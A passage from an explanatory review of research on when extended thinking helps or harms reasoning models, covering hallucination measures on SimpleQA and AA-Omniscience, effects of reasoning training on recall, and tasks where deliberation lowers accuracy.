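Here λ is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. If λ is 0, the score is ordinary accuracy. Thinking gave Gemini 9.8 points more right answers and 19.0 points more wrong ones, so it raises the score only if λ is below about 0.5 (9.8/19.0). If the harm and benefit are equal (λ = 1), thinking lowers Gemini's score from −16.5 to −25.7.

For GPT-5 on SimpleQA, thinking raises the score whatever the penalty λ for a wrong answer. On FRAMES, it raises the score unless the penalty is more than ten times the credit for a right answer. For Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, thinking lowers accuracy slightly but still raises the score for any λ above about 0.01.

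Zhao and colleagues also report the F-score, a measure that SimpleQA's makers used to combine accuracy over all questions with accuracy on the attempted ones. If c is the number of right answers, i the number of wrong ones and n the number declined, then:

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

By this measure, Gemini clearly benefited from thinking on SimpleQA, since its F-score rises from 17.8 to 26.3 percent on the figures in the table. However, a guess can raise the F-score even when it is probably wrong. Answering a question instead of declining it adds 1 to the denominator and an average of 2p to the numerator, where p is the chance that the answer is right. A guess therefore raises the score on average whenever p is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 52 percent gains on average from any guess with more than a 26 percent chance of being right.

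### More effort, more attempts

Once the models were doing some thinking, more thinking did little to improve accuracy but often raised the share of wrong answers. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its thinking grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The rise was 25 points for GPT-OSS-20B, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5.

Turning thinking on at low effort cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 24.5 to 14.9 percent, but at high effort they rose back to about 24 percent. At high effort, the model was still right about twice as often as without thinking. Its F-score stayed at about 52 percent from low to high effort, so the extra errors would not have been visible from that measure alone.

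Two models became more cautious instead. Grok-3 mini's rate of wrong answers fell by 4.4 points on SimpleQA and 8.0 on FACTS Parametric. The rate for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small distilled model, fell by 12 points on SimpleQA, but the model still gave more wrong answers than several similar models.

Zhao and colleagues traced these changes by comparing each model's responses to the same questions at two levels of thinking. For GPT-OSS-20B on SimpleQA, 95.0 percent of the new wrong answers were on questions it had declined at low effort, and the other 5 percent were on questions it had answered correctly. On the other two tests, more than 85 percent were on questions it had declined. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer on SimpleQA, it declined in 93.1 percent of cases and answered correctly in the rest.

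Part of this follows from arithmetic. If accuracy stays level, any rise in wrong answers must be matched by an equal drop in declined questions. A weak model also has few right answers to lose. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B declined 66.7 percent of SimpleQA questions and got 3.3 percent right, so refusals made up 95 percent of the responses that weren't wrong. If more thinking turned refusals and right answers into wrong answers at the same rate, about 95 percent of the new errors would still come from refusals. The figure for GPT-OSS-20B shows where its extra errors came from, but not that more thinking left its right answers intact.

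Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on FRAMES, where its smallest budget had cut its reasoning short. Of the responses that were wrong with a budget of 256 tokens but no longer wrong with 512, 71.5 percent became right.

The researchers then repeated the SimpleQA test on four models without inviting them to decline. More thinking still did not steadily improve accuracy. Wrong answers became far more common, rising to over 90 percent for Qwen3-8B and over 70 percent for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the four models made steadily fewer errors with more thinking, but this adds little to the accuracy result, because a model that almost always answers can only make fewer errors by getting more questions right.

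### How a guess becomes an answer

Some of the extra attempts occur because the model has more tokens to think with. One SimpleQA question asks for the amount of Jeffrey Epstein's bond at a Florida jail in July 2006. With 256 tokens, the summary of Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking stops as the model is about to look for the amount, and it answers "I don't know." With 512 tokens, the summary describes CNN, the *New York Times* and court documents all giving the bond as $2 million, although the model has no access to any of them. It answers $2 million instead of the correct amount, $3,000.

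The smaller budget prevented that error only by cutting the model off. But the budget does not explain the invented confirmation as easily, and Zhao and colleagues found similar passages in GPT-OSS-20B's chains of thought. They call this pattern confirmation bias, a term from psychology for favouring evidence that supports what one already believes.

The main example is a question about the year John Mylopoulos became an AAAI fellow, which was 1993. At low effort, GPT-OSS-20B lists 2011, 2012 and 2014 as possibilities, writes that it is uncertain and declines to answer. At high effort, it tries several other years, including 2004 and 2008, before suggesting "maybe in 2005". It then refers to a CV that might list the fellowship, a list on the AAAI website and an announcement it claims to remember reading. It repeatedly expresses doubt along the way, but ends up "fairly sure it's 2005" and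 gives that answer.

The chain of thought also states that AAAI named its first fellows in 2001. If that were true, 1993 would be impossible, so an invented fact had ruled out the right answer. (Gekhman and colleagues likewise found that chains containing false facts more often ended in wrong answers.)

This could happen because everything a model writes becomes part of its input. After several sentences that link Mylopoulos to 2005, the next sentence is more likely to link them again, even though the earlier sentences added no evidence.

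In a second example, from FRAMES, the model has to name the villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years earlier. It wrongly dates *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* to 2024, so it picks a game from 2014 and invents a plot for it about an alien ship called the Ark. Later it cites Wikipedia to support the invented plot. At low effort, the same model also got the date wrong, but it failed to find a villain and declined to answer.

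Zhao and colleagues also measured where GPT-OSS-20B's wrong final answers first appeared in its chains of thought. On SimpleQA, they first appeared an average of 45.7 percent of the way through at low effort and 17.2 percent at high effort. On FRAMES, the averages were 68.2 and 26.3 percent. The wrong answers also recurred more often in the longer chains. The researchers take this as further evidence that the model produces an answer early and then generates reasoning to support it.

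However, these positions are relative to the length of the chain, and GPT-OSS-20B's chains on SimpleQA were more than eight times as long at high effort. For example, 45.7 percent of the way through a 100-token chain is about the 46th token, while 17.2 percent of the way through an 800-token chain is about the 138th. The model therefore probably wrote more at high effort before its wrong answer first appeared. A longer chain also has more room to repeat anything.

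A more serious limit is that the measurement covers only wrong answers. Right answers may appear just as early and recur just as often. In Kang and colleagues' mathematics tests, models rarely changed a stated answer, whether it was right or wrong. If factual questions work the same way, these models repeat whatever answer they have proposed. The repetition would become a bias only if the model grew about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and testing that would require the same measurements on both. The evidence also comes from one fairly small model, and Zhao and colleagues do not establish what causes the extra attempts.

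### Fifteen answers instead of one

More computation doesn't always make a model more likely to answer instead of declining. When Zhao and colleagues took the most common of 15 answers to each question, accuracy improved little, but wrong answers fell in all five models they tested this way. The drop was about 8 points for GPT-5 mini, 5 for o3-mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

Voting can have this effect because wrong answers split the vote among themselves, while refusals all count as the same response. Suppose a model responds to a question 15 times. It declines six times and names a wrong year nine times, but never gives the same year more than three times. A single response is wrong 60 percent of the time, but if refusals count as votes, the most common response is "I don't know," with six votes.

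When voting removed a wrong answer from GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA, a refusal replaced it 73.9 percent of the time and a right answer 26.1 percent of the time. For Qwen3-8B, 96.7 percent of the replacements were refusals. Right answers made up a larger share for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 43.9 percent on SimpleQA and 66.7 percent on FACTS Parametric. The researchers suggest that Gemini has more factual knowledge, or that the questions in FACTS Parametric, which resemble web searches, suit Google's models.

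GPT-5 mini therefore gave more wrong answers on SimpleQA when it used extra tokens for one long chain, and fewer when it used them for many separate chains. About 11 times as much thinking raised the share of wrong answers by more than 15 percentage points, while taking 15 answers instead of one lowered it by about 8. A guess in a single chain influences everything the model writes after it, but separate chains can't influence one another, so disagreement between them remains visible.

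### "Hallucination rates" in late 2026

Companies and reviewers now often quote a hallucination rate from AA-Omniscience, a recall test run by Artificial Analysis. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private, open-ended questions, which each model answers once without tools. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy or were public and added new ones, so scores from before and after that month aren't directly comparable (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

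The test also grades some answers as partly right. Artificial Analysis defines the rate as:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so the metric is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly. Zhao and colleagues' hallucination ratio is the share of all questions answered wrongly, and the two figures can differ a great deal.

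According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59 percent at maximum effort in November, and GPT-6.2 Sol had 55 percent. The rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't get right, not of all questions. If Astra got two thirds of the questions right, for example, it would have answered 59 percent of the remaining third wrong, or about 20 percent of the whole test.

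The October figures, which allow a fuller comparison, come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the results page for the test. All are percentages except the net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

| Model and effort | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
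|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 11 | about 5 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65 | 50 | about 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 4 | about 2 | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 68 | about 70 | about 22 | 46 |

Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but Fable answered 20 percentage points more of the questions correctly and 20 points more incorrectly. Someone who can check the answers would probably prefer Fable, and anyone else would probably prefer Argon. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy twice the weight of the hallucination rate in its overall index, and Argon is clearly ahead by that formula.

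A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much either. In September, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model running without reasoning. Presumably it declined almost every question it couldn't answer. The rate can also rise when a model improves. A model that gets 50 percent of questions right and 10 percent wrong has a rate of 20 percent. If it learns the answers to another 30 percent and makes as many errors as before, its rate rises to 50 percent.

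This definition also changes how large the effect of thinking looks in Zhao and colleagues' SimpleQA results. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rises from 33 to 62 percent. GPT-5 gives over a third fewer wrong answers, but its rate falls only from 31 to 25 percent because the questions it newly gets right drop out of the denominator.

None of these comparisons between models shows the effect of thinking. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Both models were thinking at maximum effort, so the fall must come from other differences between them.

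The September results also include one model, GPT-6 Astra, at two settings. Its net score was 44 at high effort and 43 at the next setting up, so the extra thinking brought no net benefit. Astra may still have been guessing more, because a net score stays level if right and wrong answers rise by the same amount.

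## Whether training causes the harm

Developers train reasoning models mostly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. A model may pick up habits from this training that suit hard problems but not factual recall. For example, it may propose several answers to a question about a date and doubt each of them. If these habits are why thinking sometimes harms recall, different training could fix the problem.

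Researchers can't test this explanation by switching thinking on and off in one model, because both modes share the same training. They have to compare a reasoning model with the model its developers started from. If the reasoning model scores lower, training may have damaged the stored facts or the model's access to them, or the thinking itself may be unhelpful. Testing the reasoning model with thinking off too would help separate these causes.

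### Factual accuracy before and after training

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Some of the reasoning models had learned to think through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written chains of thought, usually from a stronger model. Others had learned through reinforcement learning alone, or through fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. These are the accuracies before and after, in percent:

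| Training | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| Both | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
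| Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Fine-tuning | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
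| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

Accuracy rose on both tests for the three models that had both kinds of training, and fell on at least one test for every other model. Yao and colleagues count Qwen3-32B as a fourth success, but they compared the same weights with thinking off and on, which doesn't test the effect of training.

The three successes are weaker evidence than they look. Only GLM-4-32B-Base is the starting point of its reasoning model, and the gain of 0.6 points on SimpleQA could be chance. The other two comparisons use ordinary chat models because the true starting models were unreleased or too expensive to run. The groups also differ in size, data and developer, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train any models.

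Some of the losses come from broken output. When asked for a line from the series *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated an invented quotation until it ran out of space. Such loops appeared in 14.7 percent of its wrong TriviaQA responses, and in another 4.3 percent the answer didn't match the chain of thought. Together these failures affect at most 12.5 percent of all questions, so they can't explain the whole 20.1-point loss.

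Reinforcement learning also probably didn't erase the facts from DeepMath-Zero. Its weights changed nearly 300 times less, on average, than those of GLM-4-Z1-32B, which improved. Small changes can still greatly alter a model's behaviour, but they more likely affected how the model uses its facts than which facts it stores.

### Opposite results on other tests

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, came to a gloomier conclusion. They found that models hallucinated far more after large-scale reasoning training, even when it included both stages. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 on all three of their tests:

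- On TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, its share of truthful answers fell from 53.0 to 45.2 percent.
- On HaluEval-QA, which asks which of two answers is correct, its accuracy fell from 70.6 to 51.8 percent.
- On HalluQA, a set of 450 questions in Chinese, its share of truthful answers fell from 59.1 to 51.1 percent.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Four of Li and Ng's six comparisons involve models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 using only supervised fine-tuning, and Yao and colleagues also found losses in distilled models. The findings directly conflict only on DeepSeek-R1. Both teams tested the same two models in that case, so the difference must come from the tests or how the teams ran them.

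SimpleQA rewards a model for producing an obscure fact, while TruthfulQA rewards it for avoiding a false statement and counts "I don't know" as truthful. A model that attempts more questions can therefore improve on SimpleQA and get worse on TruthfulQA. Yao and colleagues report only the share of right answers, so they can't show whether DeepSeek-R1 also gave more wrong ones. But attempting more questions doesn't explain the fall on HaluEval-QA, where the model only has to choose between two answers.

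Li and Ng read 200 questions from HaluEval-QA that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 had not. Most of R1's errors came from false steps in its reasoning. The smaller models' scores are harder to believe. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 11.6 percent right on HaluEval-QA, where random guessing would average 50. Lack of knowledge alone can't explain a score that far below chance, so the model must have systematically favoured wrong answers or often failed to give a usable one.

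OpenAI's o1 was an exception in Li and Ng's results, doing better than GPT-4o on all three tests, by 2.9 to 7.6 points. The two models probably differ in more than their reasoning training, but the result makes it harder to argue that such training always increases hallucination. A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, still describes the question as debated.

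### From mathematics to medicine

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* tests more directly whether training on mathematics and code carries over to a subject that depends on knowledge. The researchers used the same medical questions to train Qwen2.5-7B and a version that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They scored both the answers and the chains of thought, which GPT-4o had first split into steps.

The Knowledge Index is the share of steps whose medical claims agree with textbooks. Information Gain measures how much closer each step brings the model to the correct answer. After each step, another model calculates the perplexity of the correct answer, a number that is 1 when the answer is certain and rises as it becomes less likely. Information Gain is the average drop per step. Because the drops add up, it depends only on the first perplexity, the last one and the number of steps, t:

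Information Gain = (first perplexity − last perplexity) / t

If perplexity falls from 8 to 2 over three steps, the score is 2. If the same fall takes six steps, the score is 1, even though the model ends up equally close to the answer. A low score can therefore reflect a long chain rather than bad reasoning.

These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B with different training. The last column is for a mathematical version of the model:

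| Training | Knowledge Index (%) | Information Gain, medicine | Information Gain, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.4 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Fine-tuning improved medical knowledge the most but lowered Information Gain in both subjects. The researchers say that it added redundant steps, which alone would lower the score. Accuracy in mathematics still rose from 40.5 to 51.9 percent with fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning raised it further, to 61.7 percent. Based on a case study, the researchers think that reinforcement learning improved the Knowledge Index in medicine by steering the model away from chains containing false claims, without teaching it new facts.

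After the same training, the distilled model did much worse than the ordinary model on medical questions. With fine-tuning, it averaged 38.1 percent, compared with 52.8 percent for the ordinary model. Adding reinforcement learning lowered the distilled model's average to 31.5 percent and raised the ordinary model's to 60.0 percent. (The text of *Knowledge or Reasoning?* gives a smaller gap after reinforcement learning, but these figures are averages of the scores in its table.) The distilled model's Knowledge Index was also 7 to 10 points lower.

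The researchers suggest that the model's earlier training on mathematics and code hurt its performance. But DeepSeek made this distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had already specialised for mathematics, so some of the medical knowledge may have been missing before the model learned to write long chains of thought.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) makes this more plausible. Base models generally forgot little when developers trained them to reason, though the loss was moderate for knowledge and large for questions about culture. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, a close relative of the distilled model, was the exception and forgot a substantial amount in many categories.

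In other studies, the effect of mathematical training on other subjects varies. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning carries over to other tasks much better than supervised fine-tuning, which often causes forgetting. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), however, a model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics got worse at knowledge-intensive reasoning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that after Qwen3 and Gemma-3 were trained on the same mathematics problems, their scores moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. The effect therefore depends on the starting model as well as the subject of the training.

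Reasoning training may even help a model recall facts. On MedConceptsQA, a test about medical codes, DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 24 points, according to *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025). The gap shrank to 7 points when V3 was prompted to work down through the hierarchy of codes. V3 evidently had many of the facts already but didn't search for them in a useful order.

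### Training models to recall

If models think badly about facts because their thinking was trained on mathematics, training it on factual questions should help. Ma and Hewitt tested this in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. They first confirmed that the default thinking already helps: when they forced GPT-OSS-20B to leave its thinking section empty, its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 60.1 to 45.2 percent, though the model may have had little training in answering without thinking.

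The "think step-by-step" cue slightly improved recall, but in three of the four models it slightly lowered scores on the MATH problems. Ma and Hewitt take this as a sign that mathematical training had already taught the models to think well on such problems. The exception, GPT-5.2, gained 1.2 points on MATH, slightly more than on either factual test.

Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for the final answer. These are its accuracies in percent. The last column, calculated from the others, is the net gain as a share of the answers that had been wrong:

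| Test | Before | After | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 70.0 | 25 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 34.9 | 6 |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop) | 25.5 | 27.6 | 3 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.1 | 0.6 |

Fine-tuning the model on its own successful chains of thought worked less well, bringing TriviaQA to only 63.8 percent. Mathematics accuracy rose from 80.9 to 83.9 percent after the reinforcement learning.

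It isn't obvious that training taught the model to think better. Before training, it attributed *Plain Tales from the Hills* to an "Abdul Hamid" after several lines of doubt. Afterwards, its whole chain of thought was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." Ma and Hewitt found many cases like this, in which the right answer simply appeared earlier. However, the average chain got slightly longer, from 94 to 107 tokens on TriviaQA.

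Training can also improve recall when a model answers without thinking. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to give short answers immediately, and removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training. Accuracy rose by 6 to 11 points on TriviaQA and by 13 to 16 on Natural Questions. Prompting the original models for a chain of thought helped less, and not consistently. Some of the improvement that Ma and Hewitt measured may therefore come from better direct recall. They could have checked this by testing their trained model with thinking off.

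### Why SimpleQA scores hardly move

The 0.6-point gain on SimpleQA isn't statistically significant. It is small partly because the model's starting score was so low. The number of right answers rose by about a sixth on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA, but more than 95 percent of the SimpleQA answers were still wrong after training.

Reinforcement learning depends on the model sometimes getting an answer right. Yang, Zang and colleagues used a common method called GRPO, in which the model answers each question several times and the software compares the attempts:

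advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is about 2.65. If seven are right, each of them has an advantage of only 0.38. If none are right, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that gives the right answer only once in 200 tries will therefore learn nothing from 96 percent of its groups of eight attempts.

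This could explain why, when Yang, Zang and colleagues trained three models on SimpleQA itself, two got slightly worse and the third gained 0.8 points. But it doesn't explain Ma and Hewitt's result, because they trained on TriviaQA, where right answers were plentiful. What the model learned there carried over to Natural Questions but barely to SimpleQA.

The likelier reason is that the model had few SimpleQA facts it could almost recall. Yang, Zang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each Natural Questions item before training, then examined the questions the models usually got wrong. Training corrected the answers to about 52 percent of these questions when 9 to 16 of the samples contained the right answer, but only 6 to 13 percent when none did. With 256 samples per question, the untrained models could usually produce the facts that training had made easier to recall, so training mostly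 improved recall of facts the models already knew.

If SimpleQA were like Natural Questions, fixing even 6 percent of the errors would have raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by nearly 6 points, but it rose by only a tenth of that. The comparison is rough because the models and training methods differ, but it suggests that many of the SimpleQA facts were absent from the weights or almost impossible to retrieve. Retraining can supply absent facts only if the training data contains them, and longer thinking can't supply them at all.

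Larger models store more facts, so they might gain more. Yang, Zang and colleagues found a 15-point gain on Natural Questions for a model with 72 billion parameters, but they didn't report its results on SimpleQA.

### Rewarding true statements

Rewarding a model for its final answer can also reinforce false claims in its chain of thought, because training makes the whole chain more likely when the answer is right (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026, *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*).

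Atmakuru and Goyal trained six models with GRPO on TriviaQA and on questions about a collection of stories and articles. They extracted false claims from reasoning chains that earned a reward and turned each claim into a multiple-choice question, with the false claim as one of four options. After training on the chains, the models chose those claims 4.83 points more often. For false claims from questions outside the training set, the rise was only 0.17 points.

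The models memorised false claims that they had corrected a moment later about as strongly as those they had let stand. Trying a wrong path and turning back is useful in mathematics, but with facts the model still memorises the error. The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, probably because a rare right answer gets a large advantage, which also strengthens any false claims that came with it. The models also became less likely to choose "None of the above".

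The true answer wasn't among the test's options, so the test doesn't show that the models came to prefer the false claim to the truth. The models got more TriviaQA questions right after training, so the benefit outweighed the harm on that measure.

One remedy is to reward the facts in the chain of thought as well as the answer. In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) checked each chain against Wikipedia and gave credit for up to 15 supported statements. They trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models this way, after fine-tuning them on factual questions. On SimpleQA, one model's score rose from 1.92 to 4.56 percent and the other's fell from 5.19 to 4.58 percent. These percentages exclude questions the models declined to answer, so they could change even if recall did not.

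Fine-tuning probably accounts for most of the effect. A similar model with fine-tuning alone reached 4.12 percent, close to the 4.56 percent of the full method. The reward also did not penalize false statements, and Ren and colleagues added the credit for true ones only when the final answer was wrong. A chain with false claims and a right answer therefore still received the full reward, which is the case Atmakuru and Goyal warn about.

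Li and Ng closed this gap by judging each sentence separately. Their method trains the model to write fewer sentences that contradict the evidence, even when the final answer is right. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 38.2 to 58.4 percent on TruthfulQA and from 48.0 to 83.0 percent on HaluEval-QA. Its starting score on HaluEval-QA was below chance, so part of that gain may come from learning to answer in the required form. They didn't test the model on SimpleQA, so it isn't clear whether the method helps a model recall obscure facts or mainly teaches it to avoid false claims.

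## Tasks that are neither recall nor calculation

Many everyday uses of language models, such as flagging abusive messages, recognising a face or choosing the better of two answers, involve little calculation and few obscure facts. Thinking greatly improves performance on some of these tasks and greatly worsens it on others, so the division between knowledge and reasoning can't fully explain when thinking helps.

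### Tasks where deliberation hurts people

Psychologists have found that putting thoughts into words makes people worse at some tasks. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used this research to look for tasks on which a chain of thought would hurt models. They chose six tasks that people do worse when they deliberate, and predicted harm to models on the three where they thought models shared the human limitation:

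- **Artificial grammar.** The model sees 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules and has to say whether a new string follows them too. Some studies found that people do worse when they try to state the rules.
- **Faces.** The model sees a face and has to find the same person among five candidates who all fit the same description. People who describe a face in words become worse at recognising it.
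- **Vehicles.** The model sorts ten vehicles into two classes, with feedback, for up to 15 rounds. One feature gives the right class 80 percent of the time, and each vehicle also has a unique colour. People who explain the classes look for a general rule and learn more slowly.

They did not expect models to follow the human pattern on the other three tasks. People get worse at spotting a contradiction after explaining how both statements could be true, but models were mostly poor at this task to begin with. People judge the tilt of a cup of water better when they imagine the movement, but models have no experience of tilting cups. People choose worse apartments when they deliberate over a long list of features from memory, but a model has the whole list in its prompt.

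These are the results for four models, first with a direct answer and then with a chain of thought. All figures except those for vehicles are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | 87.5 → 64.4 | 70.7 → 62.7 | 65.9 → 67.7 | 68.0 → 62.0 |
| Faces | 64.0 → 51.2 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 97.8 → 94.8 | 66.0 → 54.6 |
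| Vehicles (rounds needed) | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 | – |
| Contradictions (one of three sets) | 53.2 → 93.9 | 62.7 → 58.8 | 65.2 → 67.5 | 73.2 → 68.2 |
| Water in cups | 38 → 40 | 42 → 38 | 42 → 38 | 35 → 36 |
| Apartments (clearest choices) | 80 → 87 | 72 → 84 | 81 → 95 | – |

The study's best-known figure, a drop of 36.3 points, compares two different models. On 440 of the grammar problems, GPT-4o got 94.0 percent right when answering directly, while o1-preview, which thinks by default, got 57.7 percent. The largest drop within one model was 23.1 points, for GPT-4o.

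The vehicle task shows most clearly what went wrong. After the first round, GPT-4o's prompt already contained the right class of every vehicle, so it only had to look them up. Using a chain of thought led it to apply the 80 percent rule instead, and it levelled off at about eight vehicles out of ten, as that rule would give.

On the other three tasks, as Liu and colleagues predicted, models mostly avoided the harm that thinking causes people. Their 2024 paper reports no negative effects on these tasks, although Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro both lost accuracy on two of the three sets of contradictions. The version published in 2025 calls the effects mixed. Liu and colleagues expected no harm on contradictions because the models' direct answers are poor, but this is hard to use for prediction because researchers have to test a model to find that out.

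Psychology still seems to be a good guide to where to look for tasks that extended thinking harms. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 from Sprague and colleagues' study and found that harm was more common and larger in their own.

Later work has found limits to the parallel. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the explanation for artificial grammars to tests of implicit bias and reports that it holds only in part. In *BrainBench* (2026), thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really meant but hurt on some trick wordings and naive physics questions. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer thinking was associated with more failures on questions about other people's beliefs and intentions, and that a moderate amount worked best. Harder questions could explain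 part of that correlation, but limiting thinking tokens also reduced failures.

### Palindromes and other letter puzzles

Checking whether a word reads the same backwards is easy to put into words, one letter at a time. It is harder for a language model than it looks, because the model reads tokens that may each contain several letters. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, gave models this and other letter puzzles, using both English words and random strings. These are Qwen3.6-27B's scores on 800 palindrome questions, in percent:

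| Solved examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| One | 89.9 | 81.9 |
| Four | 95.2 | 88.6 |

Thinking helped when the prompt contained no examples and hurt when it contained one or four. The examples showed only a question and an answer, which may have led the model to check less carefully, but Larni and colleagues didn't test this.

The published figures for four examples imply that thinking turned 55 right answers wrong and only two wrong answers right, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Thinking made the model less likely to say yes, and nearly all the added errors were on real palindromes. The model recognised 90.8 percent of them with thinking off and 77.3 percent with it on, and it almost never accepted a false one in either mode.

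The result doesn't extend to letter puzzles in general. Gemma4-31B did about equally well in both modes on the four easiest puzzles, where it had little room to improve. Models correctly counted the letters in English words of six or more tokens 46 percent of the time without thinking and 75 percent of the time with it. Those two figures come from partly different sets of models, so the gap between them is only a rough estimate of how much thinking helps.

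### Pictures

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them (the answer is four). Across 18 recent models, 73 percent of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

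The 73 percent is a share of errors, so it depends partly on how many visual questions the test contains. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly. The finding about extra reasoning is more useful here because it compares how much thinking helps on the two kinds of question.

A model can count the steaming mugs in a picture by checking each mug for steam and adding one to the total when it finds some. Thinking can organise those steps, but it may not help the model detect the steam. If the model's internal representation of the picture has lost that detail, more text can't restore it, just as more text can't supply a fact that the weights lack.

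Even very long thinking leaves models far behind people on some visual tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 problems at its highest effort setting, while three people averaged 96.1 percent. The problems included counting faces and tracing connected regions. The test had no condition with less thinking, so thinking may still have helped GPT-5.5.

### Judging answers

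Developers often use one model to judge another's answers. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, had three small Qwen3 models choose the better of two responses, with thinking off and on. They also compared the two verdicts on each pair. These figures, apparently for the 4-billion-parameter model, are percentages of all pairs in each category:

| Category | Only thinking right | Only direct right | Both right | Both wrong |
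|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 16.58 | 1.72 | 79.85 | 1.86 |
| Chat Hard | 22.53 | 3.96 | 56.26 | 17.25 |
| Safety | 6.15 | 2.70 | 81.54 | 9.60 |
| Chat | 2.66 | 1.82 | 93.43 | 2.10 |

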